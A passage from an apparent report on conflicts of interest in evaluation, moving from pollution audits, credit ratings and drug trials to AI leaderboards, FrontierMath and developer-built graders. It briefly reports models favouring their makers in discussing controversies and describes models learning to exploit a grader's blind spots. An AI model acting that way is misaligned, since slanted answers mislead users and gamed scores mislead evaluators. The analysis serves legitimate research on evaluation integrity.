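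Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. With checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The checks can be fairly rare if an auditor cheats often. For example, if it falsifies ten readings and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being repeated, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will be.

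Factories responded to the more honest reports by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater, although the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

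Under the old system, the regulator behaved much like the wary reader in the persuasion models. It believed the audits were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so the false reports left it uninformed more than they deceived it. Knowing the test design didn't help, because the auditors weren't following it.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the checks might eventually start colluding with auditors. About 30 per cent of factories in each system submitted no audit in the first year. Under both systems, auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so factories had time to turn on their filters. If they did, even an honest auditor's accurate readings would not have reflected the factory's usual emissions.

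### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The evidence from bond ratings comes from a historical comparison rather than an experiment. Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

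Comparing S&P with Moody's helps to rule out explanations such as a change in the economy, which should have affected both agencies. The increase was limited to bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or were of lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. According to Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia found a similar pattern when they compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same companies was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

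But Moody's ratings aren't necessarily correct. An issuer that hires an agency may also share private information with it, so a higher rating could be a better-informed one. Some evidence supports this, as agencies that switched to charging issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. The comparison is good evidence that payment raised ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them less accurate. In Gujarat, the repeat readings settled the question of accuracy.

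Charging readers doesn't guarantee neutrality either. An investor who owns a bond would like its rating to stay high. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which an investor's position biased the participants who rated companies for that investor. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A business that has built its products on one AI model might similarly welcome a reassuring evaluation of it.

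The effect of competition on ratings is harder to establish. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings as Fitch grew. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default, so better information is unlikely to explain the increase. This fits the theoretical prediction that competing agencies are more lenient. However, Fitch didn't gain customers at random, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were changing for other reasons.

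The effect of competition may also depend on which rival gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient to win business. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share.

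### Drug trials and their published designs

Drug trials are the closest match to an evaluation whose design readers can see. Before a trial starts, researchers write a protocol that sets out which patients will take part, what dose they will get, what the drug will be compared with and how doctors will measure improvement. They then assign patients to treatments at random. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people treating them know who is getting which treatment. Readers can check much of this in the published report, which usually names the funder too.

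Sponsored studies still produce better results for the sponsor. Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

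Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most items, including how they allocated patients, and better on blinding. Someone who examined the design of one study at a time could have missed the bias. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers think that sponsors can influence a study at every stage, from how the question is framed to the "spin" in the conclusions.

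There are exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs and found smaller effects in those sponsored by industry. The industry-sponsored studies still drew positive conclusions more often, with 18 of 19 favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 of the other studies. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results from its animal studies. An AI developer may likewise prefer a strict test before launch and a flattering one afterwards.

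Publishing the protocol doesn't seem to make results less favourable to the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of the trials whose full protocol was available and in 84 per cent of the rest. Only 50 trials lacked an available protocol, so the difference could easily be chance. Successful trials also probably attract more citations, which would make them overrepresented in this sample.

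A sponsor can follow a published protocol and still get a favourable result, because many of the protocol's choices are open to dispute. For example, the sponsor can compare a new drug with a placebo or a weak competitor instead of the best existing treatment. An AI developer could similarly compare its new model with a rival's outdated one.

A dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression, shows how much a trial's result can depend on the choice of doses and patients. In 1996, a review of earlier trials found that the herb worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Its researchers criticised the earlier trials for comparing the herb with antidepressants given at too low a dose. Critics replied that the patients in the Pfizer-backed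 trial were so ill that even the herb's supporters wouldn't have expected it to help them. Both sides could see which doses and patients had been used, but they still disagreed about what would have been a fair test.

The choice of outcome also matters. Merck ran a trial of its painkiller Vioxx to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than another drug. A trial designed for that purpose may include too few patients to detect a rarer harm elsewhere in the body. A company can also report different outcomes from the ones it originally chose. When researchers reanalysed the raw data from a GlaxoSmithKline trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, the drug did no better than a placebo on any measure of benefit specified in advance. A published trial plan can expose such a change only if someone compares the plan with the report.

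Finally, a sponsor can run several sound trials and publish the ones it likes. No single protocol would reveal this.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Sponsored trials might also look better because companies pay to test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials of the same drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

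Oostrom's main analysis covers 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment groups in total. A treatment counted as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer funded the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as employing one of the authors. On average, drugs outperformed the comparison treatment by 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship added 0.17, about half that amount. In trials comparing paroxetine with a placebo, for instance, the share of patients who improved was 16 percentage points higher on paroxetine with sponsorship and 2 points higher without it.

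The effect was even larger, at 0.25, when Oostrom included only drug pairs whose trials were all industry-funded. In these trials, sponsors of competing drugs could each favour their own. A reader would get a one-sided view from either company's trials alone, but would at least notice the conflict after seeing both sets.

Oostrom found that companies choose weaker drugs for comparison, but that can't explain the 0.17, which comes from trials of the same pairs of drugs. Adjusting for recorded differences in dose, trial length and patients reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. Unrecorded differences, such as how willing patients were to keep taking the drug, could still matter.

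Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials that were never published. If a sponsored drug performed one standard deviation better, the chance that its trial was published rose by about 15 percentage points. For drugs without a sponsor in the trial, the increase was 3 points and could have been chance. To estimate how many trials were missing, Oostrom looked at 163 suitable antidepressant trials publicly registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23 per cent had results in the data, which suggests there were roughly four trials for every one included. Filling the gaps with results from known unpublished trials removed about 90 per cent of the sponsorship effect.

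That figure is rough, because it assumes that the missing trials resemble the 77 unpublished ones Oostrom could find. The finding also covers only psychiatric drugs, and it was clearer for antidepressants than for antipsychotics. Even so, it suggests that readers can see how every published trial worked and still overestimate a drug. This is the same problem as ratings shopping, except that the companies chose among trials instead of rating agencies.

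### What preregistration changed

In 2005, editors of leading medical journals began to require preregistration, which meant they would publish a new trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling patients. The registry makes some of the design visible in advance. More importantly, readers can see that a trial exists before anyone knows how it will turn out, so they can notice if the results never appear.

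Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant drop. The effect was 0.19 in trials without preregistration and roughly zero in those with it, but this evidence is weaker because only about 12 per cent of the sample was preregistered.

Preregistration may not account for all of the improvement. A 2007 US law required researchers to report the results of many trials, and attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. Even so, Oostrom estimates that only about a quarter of preregistered trials report their results, and cites a 2020 investigation which found that compliance with the law was below half and that the government had never fined anyone for breaking it.

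Preregistration is best suited to the problem of missing trials, and it can also expose switched outcomes. But a company can register a trial against a weak competitor, run it exactly as promised and publish every number, and the comparison will still make its drug look better than it is.

Suspicious patterns in published numbers are another possible warning, but their absence means little. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just inside the legal limit was a sign that auditors were inventing data. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for a similar cluster just past the usual threshold for statistical significance in trials reported to the US registry, and found none (*P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*). Anyone can run this check on published scores. It can reveal results adjusted to clear a pass mark, but not trials that the sponsor never reported.

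### Telling readers about a conflict of interest

When a report names its funder, readers can discount the result. Oostrom cites an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues as evidence that doctors discount trials funded by drug companies. It is less clear that people discount by the right amount, or that advisers behave the same after disclosing a conflict.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of conflicts of interest and their disclosure in an experiment with jars of coins. One participant, the estimator, guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for an accurate guess. An adviser with a better view of the jar suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. When advisers earned more for high guesses, only some estimators were told how their adviser was paid.

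Estimators didn't discount conflicted advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict, and advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Suppose that a jar holds $15. An adviser whose conflict is hidden suggests $18, and the estimator guesses $17. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $23 and the estimator knocks off $4, guessing $19. The estimator has become more sceptical and less accurate. (These numbers are invented.)

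Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse, and they examined both further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. In a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain explains why readers find it hard to correct for the bias. They would have to know how much the conflict had affected the advice, but most people associate conflicts with deliberate lying and overlook unconscious bias. They would also have to ignore a number they had already seen. In one experiment, people's guesses about the year of Attila the Hun's defeat moved towards a "date" they had just calculated from their own phone numbers. A benchmark score may influence readers in the same way, even when a note beside it clearly states who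 paid for it.

The effect on advisers is better supported than the harm to readers. A database of replications lists Sah's (2019) direct replication of the 2011 work by Cain and colleagues as successful. But both Sah and the original researchers found little or no evidence that disclosure led readers to give higher estimates, become less accurate or discount more, so it would be wrong to conclude that disclosure usually harms readers.

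Other experiments have found disclosure more effective. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, respond that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers of an AI evaluation seldom have such a clear signal, since an evaluator's bias may be unintended.

The effect of disclosure also depends on what other advice readers have. In experiments by the law professor Robertson, mandatory disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available. But it could hurt them when the conflicted advice was sound, because they discounted it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to the coin-jar experiment. They found that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.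 The clients in their experiment were the people using the advice, but when a developer chooses the evaluator, competition rewards evaluators who please the developer.

All these experiments are about disclosing a tie, which is different from showing readers the test. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), a laboratory test of the persuasion models, came closer to studying what happens when readers see the test. A sender publicly chose a plan for reporting a fact to a receiver, who then guessed the fact. The sender was better off if the receiver made a particular guess. The researchers varied the chance that the sender could secretly revise the plan after learning the truth. In some sessions the sender could lie, and in others only tell the truth or say nothing.

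If senders can lie, the theory predicts that receivers will learn more when the sender is bound to its plan, because binding makes its messages more believable. If senders can't lie, it predicts that receivers will learn less from a bound sender. Without binding, receivers treat silence as bad news, which pushes senders to reveal everything. A bound sender can plan to stay silent after some good news too, so its silence is weaker evidence of bad news.

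Participants' behaviour moved in the predicted directions, but some senders paid too little attention to whether their plan was binding. As a result, receivers learned more when senders couldn't lie, even in conditions where the theory predicted no difference. A published reporting plan is therefore most useful when readers can't check the results. If they can, a plan that openly allows the evaluator to leave results out may make those omissions seem acceptable.

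### How well the evidence fits AI

Gujarat's auditors most closely resemble AI evaluators who work for developers, because they were separate firms that depended on their clients. In many of Oostrom's trials, the sponsor both paid for the test and helped run it, so the results may be more relevant to developers' own evaluations. None of the effect sizes can simply be applied to AI. Sponsorship accounted for about half of a psychiatric drug's apparent advantage, but there is no reason to expect the same fraction for a programming score.

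AI evaluation also lacks an agreed correct answer to check results against. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant again. A second AI evaluator could rerun the first's hacking tasks and discover that the first had invented a score or reported only its best attempt. But if the tasks were too easy or too narrow to show what the model could do, both evaluators would get the same misleading result. Repeat checks are better at catching false reporting than biased test design.

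There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. Random assignment made it hard for a Gujarat auditor to win repeat business by being lenient. If only four evaluators can test advanced models, random assignment will give each evaluator a quarter of a developer's releases on average, and its staff may still hope for jobs with that developer. Having so few developers also makes experiments difficult. There are only 20 ways to divide six developers into two groups of three, so even the most extreme difference in a chosen direction would arise by chance one time in 20. Randomising individual model releases would provide more data, but evaluators might carry habits from one arrangement into another, as auditors in Gujarat did after a check.

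Evidence that an old drug trial was biased can still improve treatment, because drugs can stay in use for decades. The trials in Oostrom's data go back to 1969, and Prozac, approved in 1987, is still in common use. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a model within months, before anyone has finished investigating a suspicious result. The finding would then be more useful for judging the evaluator than for choosing the model.

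AI evaluations are much easier to repeat than drug trials, which is a large advantage. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, and researchers can't repeat it on the same patients as if they had never been treated. An evaluator can run the same tasks on the same version of a model many times, as long as the developer keeps that version available. Oostrom had to search through decades of trials to find drugs that had been tested under different sponsors. AI researchers could set up such a comparison themselves by having paid and unpaid evaluators test the same model.

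## Public benchmarks and leaderboards: documented cases of developer influence

In March 2025, researchers at the AI developer Cohere entered two identical copies of a model on Chatbot Arena without telling the organisers. The leaderboard, now called Arena, scores models using users' votes between pairs of answers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. A developer that could see both scores and publish only the higher one would gain four places without improving its model.

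Cohere's test measured an effect on scores, but in most other documented cases, outsiders know only that a developer had a chance to raise its score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Arena let developers test unreleased models under codenames, gave them the results privately, and published scores only for models that became available to the public. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used this option in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, drawing on about 2 million contests between models, including 5,800 that they collected themselves between January and March 2025. In those 5,800 they found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images.

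Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's and Google's. They disclose that some of the group had entered models on the leaderboard. The study includes the test with identical copies.

As in ratings shopping, publishing the best of N scores inflates the result even if all N versions are identical. The best of N is too high by e<sub>N</sub>σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. For normally distributed errors, e<sub>N</sub> is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The margins of error in Cohere's test, about 20 points either way, imply a σ of about 10. With 3,000 votes for each version, σ would fall to about 6.

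| Identical versions tested | Average gain if σ is 10 points | Average gain if σ is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 27 | 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 22 | 13 |

A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53 per cent of their contests. This small difference in quality can move a model up several places on a leaderboard where many models have similar scores.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures conflict. One passage puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions and another at about 50 points for 20, although testing more versions can't lower the expected maximum. According to Arena's *Our response*, the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 13 for nearly the same case. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a σ of about 65, so Arena's estimate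 of the gain from luck is much more plausible.

Arena adds that the gain fades as new users vote. If it pools old and new votes, a model that was 12 points too high after 3,000 private votes will still be 6 points too high after another 3,000, and 1 point too high after 33,000. The inflation is therefore greatest at launch, when it is also most useful to developers, who routinely cite their Arena rankings in launch announcements (The Next Web, 2026).

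Real versions also differ in quality. Cohere entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time, so Arena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant. If the true scores of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 10 points, and random error had the same standard deviation, the winner would beat the average version by about 28 points. Half of that lead would come from a higher true score and would remain however many people voted.

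Arena regards the lasting part as a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best model. This defence is fair if the version Arena's voters like best is also the best for everyone else and the developer releases it. Meta, however, entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and released a different one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the version that the public could download.

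Nobody outside the companies knows how much Meta or Google gained from private testing, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. Arena's scoring code was public, but readers didn't know how many versions a company had tested to get a published score, or what the other versions had scored.

### What developers learn from the votes

Private testing also gives developers data, because those that host their own models see every prompt that Arena's users send to them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Developers can therefore see part of the test, even though nobody writes the questions in advance.

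Singh and colleagues tested how much this data helps by training models on mixtures that contained different amounts of it. As its share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks improved little.

Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed questions, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6 per cent correlation between Arena-Hard and the live leaderboard, but that correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve a related score, but not how much any company's Arena score rose.

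Arena also disputes several other points:

| Point in dispute | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of the data | 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models, including those whose developers release only the weights |
| Rules on private testing | No officially stated policy, and probably only some developers knew | Public since 1 March 2024, and any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows |
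| Favoured developers | Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most | Large companies build more models, and Cohere itself tested nine before release in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI |
| Different scores for identical copies | A developer can gain by submitting twice | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise |
| How often a model appears | In up to 34% of a day's contests for Google and OpenAI, and 3.3% for Reka, a small developer | The best models appear more often to give users a better experience |

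The dispute about open models is largely about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that open-weight models received 29.7 per cent of the data and fully open-source models 8.9 per cent. The total, 38.6 per cent, is close to Arena's figure. Arena is also right that the gap between the identical copies is noise, but a developer can still benefit from that noise if it can pick the better result.

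It is harder to say whether Arena favoured large companies. Some developers may not have known about the rule, even if it was public and open to all, but a university group may also not have 27 versions to test.

### Arena's new rules and new customers

In May 2025, the organisation then called LMArena revised its rules (LMArena, 2025). If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel before a release, the released model's score would be provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. LMArena also promised to list every model it retired from the contests. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that effectively disappeared without notice, while the official list had 47.

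The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) are stricter. A score that includes pre-release votes is now preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however few versions the developer tested. A developer that wants a public score shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can test the public version. These changes address scores inflated by luck and mismatches between tested and released models, as happened with Llama 4.

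The 2026 rules still allow developers to test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The rules require neither, so a reader still can't tell whether a score belongs to the only version tested or to the best of 27. In 2025 LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the 2026 rules mention only a fraction of the data collected.

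Private testing remains common among leading developers. OpenAI, for instance, tried out GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Arena now also earns money from the companies it ranks. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its paid evaluations can't explain the private testing in early 2025, because Arena became a company only that April and, by its own account, launched its first commercial product in September.

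In its funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and said it was taking on this role. It also launched a ranking of how well models keep to what users want, for example by not claiming to have finished a task when they haven't. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top. There is no evidence that OpenAI's being a customer affected its models' positions, but Arena's rules don't require it to disclose which of the developers it ranks are customers, or how much they pay.

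### FrontierMath and the company that owned the questions

While developers could choose which score to publish on Arena, OpenAI owned the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming a funder. In December, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support around the same time, but not who owned the problems or who could see them.

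Epoch AI later disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned all of them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Rival developers therefore lacked material that OpenAI had, whether or not OpenAI used it.

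The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing its involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for them. In its first explanation, which appears in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentioned contractual limits on what it could say. It later said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. These accounts can both be true if Epoch AI was allowed to mention a sponsor but not to name it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that it should have pushed harder to be open from the start.

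OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A developer could still gain an advantage without training on them by using them to choose between versions of a model, which would be best-of-N selection on a test it owned. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide o3's development in any way, and nobody has shown that its access raised o3's score.

Epoch AI's safeguard was the holdout set. Epoch AI first described these problems as unseen by OpenAI, but according to the later statement, OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions. The set was also still being finalised, and *bruce's Shortform* warned readers not to take the earlier assurances to mean that it already existed. A developer with only the problems could still hire mathematicians to solve them, although this would take far more effort than looking up the answers.

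Fifty problems are also too few to detect anything but a large advantage. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25 per cent on both the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and the 50 whose solutions it does not. By chance alone, the difference between the model's two scores would have a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points. The difference would have to be at least about 13 points to be convincing evidence that access had helped, and then only if the two sets were equally hard.

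If Epoch AI had disclosed the ownership and access terms in November 2024, readers could have treated o3's score with more caution from the day OpenAI announced it, though they still wouldn't have known how much to discount it. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. OpenAI has commissioned another set of harder problems from Epoch AI.

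### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. It launched its SEAL leaderboards in May 2024. In the launch post, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), it called itself a third-party evaluator and said that nobody could game its private datasets. The first rankings covered 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*.

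In June 2025 Meta, one of those companies, paid around $15 billion for a non-voting 49 per cent stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI and Google are reportedly dropping Scale's services*. The stake gives Meta no formal say in how Scale runs its leaderboards, but Meta gains when Scale does well, and Wang now works on models that Scale ranks while serving as a Scale director.

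After Scale AI's deal with Meta, Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Meta would have no preferential access and would remain a customer like any other (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). OpenAI stopped working with Scale soon after the deal, but a spokesperson said that OpenAI had already begun to wind down the relationship (Fortune, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025).

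Scale continued to rank models and in September 2025 launched SEAL Showdown, which uses votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

The deal gave Meta an opportunity to influence SEAL, but there seems to be no published evidence that it improved Meta's scores. Researchers could test for this by comparing Meta's rank on SEAL with its rank on other leaderboards, before and after June 2025, as economists did with the ratings of S&P and Moody's. The comparison would be weak unless Meta released many models in both periods. Meta's rank could also have shifted because Scale changed its tests at the same time for unrelated reasons.

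Meta's stake in Scale was in the news, so readers could easily learn about it, but they cannot check who at either company has seen the private questions. Scale has a commercial incentive to prevent a leak, since other developers would presumably stop buying its data if they discovered favouritism. That incentive weakens as those customers leave.

### When developers run the test themselves

For many benchmarks, the developer downloads the tasks, runs its own model on them and announces the score. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model tries to repair faults in real software projects, and automated tests check the repairs. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron tried to reproduce OpenAI's published score for its model o1 and got a much lower one. Reiter concludes that OpenAI had altered the set-up in a way that might be justifiable but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

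This is a second-hand account of a single attempt, so it can't establish which set-up was fairer. Cuadron's harness may have understated o1's ability, or OpenAI's may have given o1 help that competing models didn't get. A large gap between two runs of the same model suggests that the score partly measures the software around the model.

Smaller choices also affect the score. Suppose a model can solve 250 of 500 tasks, but the developer leaves out 50 that don't run properly on its computers. If the model can solve only five of those 50, its score rises from 50 to 54 per cent. The developer may have a sound technical reason for excluding them, but the score is no longer comparable with a rival's score on all 500.

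Visible design is a better remedy here than it was on Arena. If a developer publishes its harness, the number of attempts and the excluded tasks, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test under the same conditions or a competitor's. This lets others work out how much the set-up contributed to a score, although scores from different set-ups still aren't comparable. Readers of a leaderboard should look for such differences too, since Arena's 2026 rules let a developer choose its model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

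### Graders built by developers

SWE-bench can check answers automatically by running tests on the repaired software. Many other tasks have no such check, and evaluators often use a language model as the grader. An OpenAI model grading answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models might favour OpenAI's answers, even if the evaluator has no tie to OpenAI.

Two studies from 2026 looked for this and didn't find it. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play criminals in 40 simulated tasks, set in 11 places such as a prison and a shopping mall. Models in four judge roles estimated each action's chance of success. One judge was also a player, and every judge came from a company with at least one model among the players.

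To detect favouritism, Tang and colleagues compared how far each judge rated a player above that judge's own average with how far the other three judges rated the same player above theirs. For example, if Google's judge put Google's player 5 percentage points above its average and the others put it 3 points above theirs, the deviation would be 2 points. The deviations were between −2.1 and +4.6 points for the four pairs in which the judge and player were different models from the same company, and −0.8 for the judge that graded itself. All of these were within the range for pairs from different companies, −6.5 to +5.1.

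With only five such pairs, the comparison could miss a modest bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were only 2.2 points apart in the study's main ranking, so even a 3-point bias could change their order. Two of the four judges also came from the same company, ByteDance. If both favoured ByteDance's player, comparing one of these judges with a group that included the other would hide part of the bias.

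Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favour their makers by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI responded more favourably to their own makers' controversies than to other companies'. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete praise for the maker and complete condemnation of everyone else. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such tendency.

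Finke and Casper also used language models to grade the responses, and these graders showed no partiality. The graders weren't given the name of the company whose model had written each response, so they could have favoured a company only by recognising its model from the text. The result doesn't show that graders would remain impartial if they were given the names, so removing developers' names from answers before grading is a sensible precaution for evaluators.

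A grader can also distort a comparison without favouring anyone, if the developer has already used it to improve the model. Suppose a model drafts 100 answers, of which 50 are right. The developer's grader accepts all the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, and the developer discards the rest. That leaves 60 answers, 10 of them wrong. An outside evaluator that uses the same grader will pass all 60, for a score of 100 per cent, although only 83 per cent are right. A different grader with the same error rate, but whose errors are unrelated to the first grader's, would pass the 50 right answers and about two of the wrong ones, for a score of 87 per cent.

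Training can have the same effect as discarding answers, because the developer rewards the model for answers that the developer's grader accepts. The model therefore learns to make the mistakes that the grader misses, and an evaluation that uses the same grader will miss them too. Switching to another company's grader helps less if the two graders were trained on similar data and tend to make the same mistakes.

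Evaluators can name their grader, but readers also need to know whether the developer used that grader in training, and usually only the developer can tell them. Even without that information, people can check a random sample of the grader's decisions. Tang and colleagues had two graduate-level reviewers rate the grader's decisions on about 200 important turns from the simulated crimes, and the ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5.

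## Safety evaluations before release: who pays, who gets access and who publishes

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the developer's agreement. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were the developers' own, which leaves about two per card from other organisations. The same few outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to test.

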